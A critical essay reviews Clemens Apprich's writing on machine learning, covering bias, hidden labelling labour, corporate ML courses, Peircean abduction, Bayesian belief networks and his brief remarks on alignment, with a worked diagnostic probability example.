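He also conflates two meanings of "bias". In statistics, bias is a model's tendency to keep making the same error. Apprich takes this meaning from a textbook account of overfitting, which happens when a model learns the accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. He then moves directly to discussing prejudice. But a network that links nurses with women has usually found a pattern that also holds in new text, so it hasn't overfitted. The model is doing well by statistical standards, which is why training it on more text of the same kind won't remove the prejudice.

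The "secret agents" of the title are partly people, such as the workers who labelled the pictures in ImageNet by hand. Researchers used this collection of more than 14 million pictures to train and test image recognition. Many of the labellers worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Its name comes from an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Apprich borrows Karl Marx's idea of the fetish, a product that seems to have value by itself because nobody sees the work that went into it. He argues that AI looks autonomous as long as the labellers stay out of sight.

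His fullest account of the technological unconscious is in *Vom Wahn- und Wahrsprechen des technologisch Unbewussten* (2018), whose title plays on the German words for delusion and truth. Media technologies shape what people perceive and say, mostly without their noticing, and most data now passes between machines. This hidden layer sometimes becomes visible by accident. In March 2018 Amazon's voice assistant Alexa began to laugh for no apparent reason and frightened its owners. Apprich thinks the laughter reminded them that a device in their home was recording them, which they knew but preferred to forget. Owners may have felt that way, but Amazon treated the laugh as a fault to fix, so it is poor evidence of what Alexa normally does.

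The article's best passage is about responsibility. Apprich asks whether anyone can sue a discriminating algorithm, and where a man can turn when a program has classed him as a likely attacker. He concludes that the real problem is that societies hand political decisions to machines because they believe the machines are more objective. The unconscious layer worries him less, since human culture has always had one. The claim about political decisions is stronger than the psychoanalysis around it and would hold without Freud or Lacan. Apprich also uses "unconscious" loosely. He applies it to the work of people paid to label pictures, which is hidden from customers but known to the company that pays for it. A disclosure law could make that work visible to customers.

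### A second look at Google's course

In 2019 Apprich suggested that artists and activists take Google's crash course in machine learning. He later studied the course and trusted it less. *Learning machine learning* (2023), which he wrote with Inga Luchs and Marcel Broersma, examines Google's Machine Learning Crash Course and IBM's introductory course on machine learning with the programming language Python.

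The three combined two methods to learn what technical knowledge and assumptions the courses pass on, and what the companies gain from offering the courses for free. In a walkthrough, researchers go through a product step by step as a user would and record what they see and are asked to do. In critical discourse analysis, they examine the wording to find out whose interests it serves.

Luchs, Apprich and Broersma found that the courses help Google and IBM to recruit talent and to make their own infrastructure and models dominant. When Google opened its course to the public, Rosenberg (2018) announced in *Machine Learning Crash Course* that the exercises would introduce TensorFlow, Google's own software. More than 18,000 Google employees had taken the course by then. The three also argue that the companies influence how people picture machine learning, and therefore how researchers develop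 it. Both firms present AI as fair and democratic, but the three see a stark contrast between this image and the companies' pursuit of efficiency and the reach of their products. They call for alternative infrastructures.

This adds to the argument of 2018, which was mostly about data and categories. If many newcomers learn from the companies what a good model is, the companies' priorities can spread well beyond their own products, though a free course that serves a company can also teach people enough to criticise it. A close reading of two courses can't show how far those priorities have spread. That would require following the students to see which tools they use and where they end up working.

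Kleinfeld (2024) announced a major update to Google's course in November 2024, in *Our Machine Learning Crash Course goes in depth on generative AI*, so some details of the 2023 analysis may be out of date. Kleinfeld still wrote that the original goal was to "democratize" access to knowledge about machine learning.

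## How does he think machines could learn, and what does he say about alignment?

In *Learning How to Learn* (2025), an article in the journal *Computational Culture*, Apprich argues that a machine can learn something new only if it can form hypotheses, and that neural networks do this badly or not at all. He prefers Bayesian belief networks because users can see the assumptions these models start from. He thinks this could also help with the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue goals that fit human values and intentions.

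Apprich begins with an old dispute about whether machines can surprise us. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about a planned mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, thought they could not, because machines only follow instructions. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that this wrongly assumes a mind immediately sees every consequence of a fact it learns. Even people need years of training before they have new ideas. Turing therefore proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. Apprich thinks people who build and debate AI have largely forgotten the education.

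### Deduction, induction and abduction

Apprich takes his three kinds of inference from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained them with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in the bag are white, and a handful came from the bag, then the handful must be white. Induction goes from cases to a rule, so after several white handfuls you conclude that the whole bag is probably white. Abduction means forming a hypothesis that would explain what you have observed. If you find white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans, you guess that they came from the bag, though you could be wrong.

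Peirce came to see the three kinds of inference as steps in an inquiry. Abduction supplies an idea, deduction works out what would follow if it were true, and induction tests whether those consequences hold. He called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea".

Apprich describes symbolic AI as working by deduction from rules, and neural networks as working by induction from examples. He illustrates the difference with machine translation. Programmers used to write down the vocabulary and grammar of two languages, and the resulting translations were so clumsy that they became internet jokes. At the end of 2016, Google Translate switched to neural networks, which learn the patterns from examples, and the change immediately silenced many sceptics.

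But a model trained on past data predicts that past patterns will continue. Apprich mentions a program that Austria's employment service developed in 2018 to classify job seekers and allocate support. If women have had worse chances in the labour market, such a program predicts that they will again, and a service that acts on the prediction can help make it true.

He also quotes the researcher Luke Stark, who writes that machine learning systems "cannot be anything other than abductive". Apprich notices that this seems to contradict the claim that neural networks only induce. He answers that people put hypotheses into a network before training starts, when they choose which features of the data matter, what structure the network has and what counts as a good result. Users then take the output for something the data has proved. Stark also spoke at a workshop that Apprich introduced in Vienna.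 The University of Applied Arts Vienna's description of the workshop, *Abductive Inference*, contrasts classical statistics, which emphasized models people could interpret, with newer methods that put prediction first.

Apprich criticizes neural networks for hiding the assumptions built into them and for being unable to discover anything. The first criticism is easier to defend, and it could be true even if the second is false.

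### Weak and strong abduction

Apprich borrows the distinction between weak and strong abduction from the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli. Weak abduction means choosing the explanation that is probably true, or close to the truth, given what people already know. Strong abduction means producing a new idea. For example, a doctor who explains a rash as measles is using weak abduction, because the doctor chooses from known diseases. It took strong abduction to first propose that invisible organisms cause disease.

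Pasquinelli thinks that machine learning can manage only weak abduction. Luciana Parisi (2019), in *Critical Computation*, is more hopeful, and Apprich quotes her view that machines could form hypotheses about things that no one can observe. Apprich leaves the question open. He thinks that machines arguably perform weak abduction already, and that strong abduction depends less on how people use the technology now than on how they could use it. So far, he writes, people have used machine learning mainly to solve problems rather than to find them.

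### A diagnosis with numbers

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with probabilities that a program updates as evidence comes in. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1985. Apprich describes a network for medical diagnosis that links a disease to its symptoms and risk factors and takes its starting probabilities from medical records. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented.

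Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people who have a disease and in 9% of people who don't. The disease affects 1% of people without a certain risk factor and 10% of people with it. These last two figures are the priors, the probabilities of disease before the doctor knows about any symptom.

| Out of 10,000 people | Without the risk factor | With the risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 1,000 |
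| Ill, with the symptom | 90 | 900 |
| Healthy, with the symptom | 891 | 810 |
| Everyone with the symptom | 981 | 1,710 |
| Chance of illness, given the symptom | 90/981, about 9% | 900/1,710, about 53% |

The last row follows from Bayes' theorem, which divides the probability of being ill and having the symptom by the probability of having the symptom. For the first column, that is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99), or about 0.09. Two patients with the same symptom have very different probabilities of illness because their priors differ. Anyone who thinks 10% is too high can use a lower number and see how the result changes.

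The diagram also assumes, less obviously, that healthy people with the risk factor have the symptom no more often than other healthy people. It has arrows from the risk factor to the disease and from the disease to the symptom, but none directly from the risk factor to the symptom. The assumption is false if the risk factor is smoking and the symptom is a cough. If 30% of healthy smokers cough, a coughing smoker's chance of having the disease falls from 53% to 25%. A lung specialist could quickly notice the missing arrow, but she could not find the same mistake by looking at a neural network's weights.

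For Apprich, another advantage of this use of expert knowledge is that belief networks typically need less data. He compares them to children, who don't need thousands of examples to picture a chair.

However, the example shows only weak abduction. The program compares diseases already in the diagram. If a patient has a disease that nobody has described, the program will still divide the probability among the known ones. Apprich hopes that belief networks may also point towards strong abduction, but Bayes' theorem only rates hypotheses that someone already has. He comes close to this objection in a note, where he says that Peirce's abduction was about discovering theories, while modern logicians usually use the term for evaluating them. A belief network only evaluates hypotheses, so he would need another mechanism to discover them, which he doesn't describe in detail.

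He also hopes that these networks will represent causes where other methods find only correlations. This too depends largely on the expert. The calculations would give the same results if the arrow ran from a symptom, such as a cough, to the disease, so a doctor has to supply the knowledge that the disease causes the cough.

### What he says about alignment

Apprich discusses the alignment problem by name in one short passage. He writes that Bayesian epistemology, the theory that beliefs come in degrees and should change with the evidence, can provide "a way of addressing the alignment problem in AI". His reason is that to build more trustworthy AI, people need to understand how a system makes its decisions and what they can learn from those decisions.

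This is a reasonable point, because inspectors who could read what a system assumes would have a better chance of catching a dangerous mistake before anyone relied on it. But alignment is about goals, and a belief network of this kind contains only beliefs. It can put a patient's chance of illness at 53%, but the doctor can't decide whether to treat the patient from that number alone. If a missed case does as much harm as a needless treatment, she should treat the patient at 53% and not the one at 9%. If a missed case is twenty times worse, she should treat both. Somebody has to decide how much worse a missed case is, because medical data can't settle that.

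Making a system's assumptions readable also doesn't settle whose values count. Suppose the Austrian employment program openly listed being a woman as a factor that lowers a person's chances of finding work. An official could defend this as an accurate description of the labour market. A job seeker could reply that it will keep her out of a training course. Both can see the assumption, but they disagree about what the service is for. Apprich's partial answer is that the people a system affects should contribute their knowledge to it. He cites the critic Dan McQuillan, who argues that participants know which data is reliable and which responses matter most. This would let the job seeker contribute, but Apprich doesn't say who decides if she and the official still disagree.

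In a note to the passage, he names two initiatives that use Bayesian learning to build more robust systems, the Bayes-Duality Project and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley center is known for a different idea, machines that start with uncertain estimates of what people want and update them from what people do. Apprich doesn't discuss this idea, though it is closer to the alignment problem than a readable diagram is, because it applies Bayesian reasoning to the goals themselves.

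In another note, Apprich discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers widely use to fit chatbots to human wishes, though he doesn't mention alignment there. People compare a model's answers, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. He sees this as an extended version of Turing's teacher and pupil, and as evidence that machines do not simply "learn by themselves". Given his interest in hidden labour, he might also have asked whose preferences the model learns.

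Size is also a problem, because a belief network normally needs a probability for every combination of a variable's direct causes. A disease with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, and one with thirty needs more than a billion. Engineers can reduce the number by assuming that the causes act separately, but then they must defend that assumption too. Apprich concedes that causality may be too complex for these networks to capture, which would limit what they can learn. A chatbot's next word can depend on thousands of earlier ones, and no expert could draw that diagram. If a computer drew it and filled in billions of probabilities, nobody could read them all, and the network would lose the clarity that leads Apprich to recommend it.

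In the article, Apprich mentions that alignment matters more as systems become "more powerful and autonomous", but only while defining the problem. He doesn't say how large he thinks the danger is, and he doesn't discuss catastrophic risk from AI or AI regulation.

### Can neural networks only repeat what is already there?

At the end of the article, Apprich writes that neural networks "can only repeat what is already there". He wrote this in 2025 about the models of the time, but his reason, that networks work by induction, would apply to later models too.

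When the article appeared, AI models had already produced new mathematics. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model write short programs, runs and scores them, and gives the best ones back to the model to improve. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points you can pick in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. A later system, AlphaEvolve, works in a similar way. In May 2025 Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs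 7 × 7 = 49. Neither result was in the literature, so the models could not have copied it.

Apprich's account of weak abduction does allow the reply that the models did not find the problems they solved, since mathematicians had posed both long before. He also quotes the political geographer Louise Amoore, who describes machine learning as starting from a target and working backwards to reach it. A model that looks for a bigger set or a shorter calculation also has its target in advance.

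The reply works only for a narrower claim than the one he made. Apprich himself quotes Peirce's view that the parts of a new hypothesis are already in our minds, and that the insight lies in putting them together in a way nobody had thought of. By that standard, a faster way to multiply matrices is a new idea even if the model had already learned every technique in it. These two results don't settle whether AI can also choose which questions are worth asking.

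They do support his wish to combine the two traditions of AI. Both systems pair a language model with a program that scores each attempt by explicit rules, much as symbolic AI would. But the neural networks produced the ideas, which Apprich thought they could not do.

### *Errant Intelligence*

Routledge published Apprich's book about machine learning, *Errant Intelligence*, on 8 June 2026. In it, Apprich (2026) treats errors and deviations as a source of new knowledge and argues that logic and language are a better model for AI than the brain. An earlier working title was "Animated Intelligence", according to the University of Applied Arts Vienna.

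*Errant Intelligence* runs from early automatons through the Turing machine and language programs to today's machine learning. Its four main chapters, "Dancing with Machines", "Talking to Machines", "Dreaming of Machines" and "Learning from Machines", probably follow roughly this order. The first shares its title with a chapter Apprich published in 2021. "Talking to Machines" fits the history of language programs, and "Dreaming of Machines", the longest at 29 pages, is the most likely place for his psychoanalytic account of the technological unconscious. The title "Learning from Machines" reverses the usual question of how machines learn from us, and Apprich had already written in 2025 that the learning goes both ways.

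His interest in error follows from his interest in abduction. Peirce called the abductive guess an act of "extremely fallible insight", and a system that never risked being wrong could never go beyond its data. Apprich contrasts this with the picture of AI as smooth optimisation. But nobody learns anything from most errors, and in medicine or policing they can do a lot of harm. Peirce's remedy was to test each guess before relying on it. The idea is sound on that condition, though the testing then matters as much as the error.

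Apprich had already argued against the brain as a model for AI in *Die Maschine auf der Couch* (2019), where he says that there is no artificial intelligence. An artificial hip replaces a natural one, he says, but it is unclear what natural thing an artificial intelligence would replace. He traces the comparison between brains and computers to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 treated a neuron as something that either fires or doesn't. This let them represent it as a statement that is true or false, and engineers could later build it as a switch that is on or off. Apprich concludes that the "brain" AI researchers imitate was a logical model from the start.

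He finds a different approach in PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote at Stanford around 1970. PARRY played a 28-year-old man with a gambling problem who believed that the betting mafia was after him, and it searched everything its partner wrote for signs of malice. Colby thought that paranoid behaviour came from a structure of rules rather than a physical fault in the brain. Apprich uses this to argue that thinking has a symbolic side that wiring can't explain. PARRY is also a warning about his later hopes for readable assumptions, because it misread the conversation even though a programmer could look up the beliefs written into it.

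In the conclusion of *Errant Intelligence*, Apprich argues that neural networks remain tied to symbolic logic because they run on computers, which consist of logic gates. This is true of the hardware, but it proves less than he wants. A weather simulation also runs on logic gates, but we can't predict rain by studying logic. Symbolic AI used rules about subjects such as grammar or diseases, whereas a computer running a neural network follows rules for adding and multiplying numbers, and what the network has learned about grammar is in its weights. Apprich also moves too quickly from the incompleteness of axiomatic systems to that of all knowledge. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, but his proof doesn't establish what a doctor or a historian can know.

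Apprich's better argument, which he had already made in 2018, is that a neural network learns a language other people made. A theory of artificial neurons alone would leave out most of what the chatbot has learned. He doesn't want to go back to symbolic AI, and his argument doesn't require it, since a neural network can learn from a symbolic culture without working by explicit rules.
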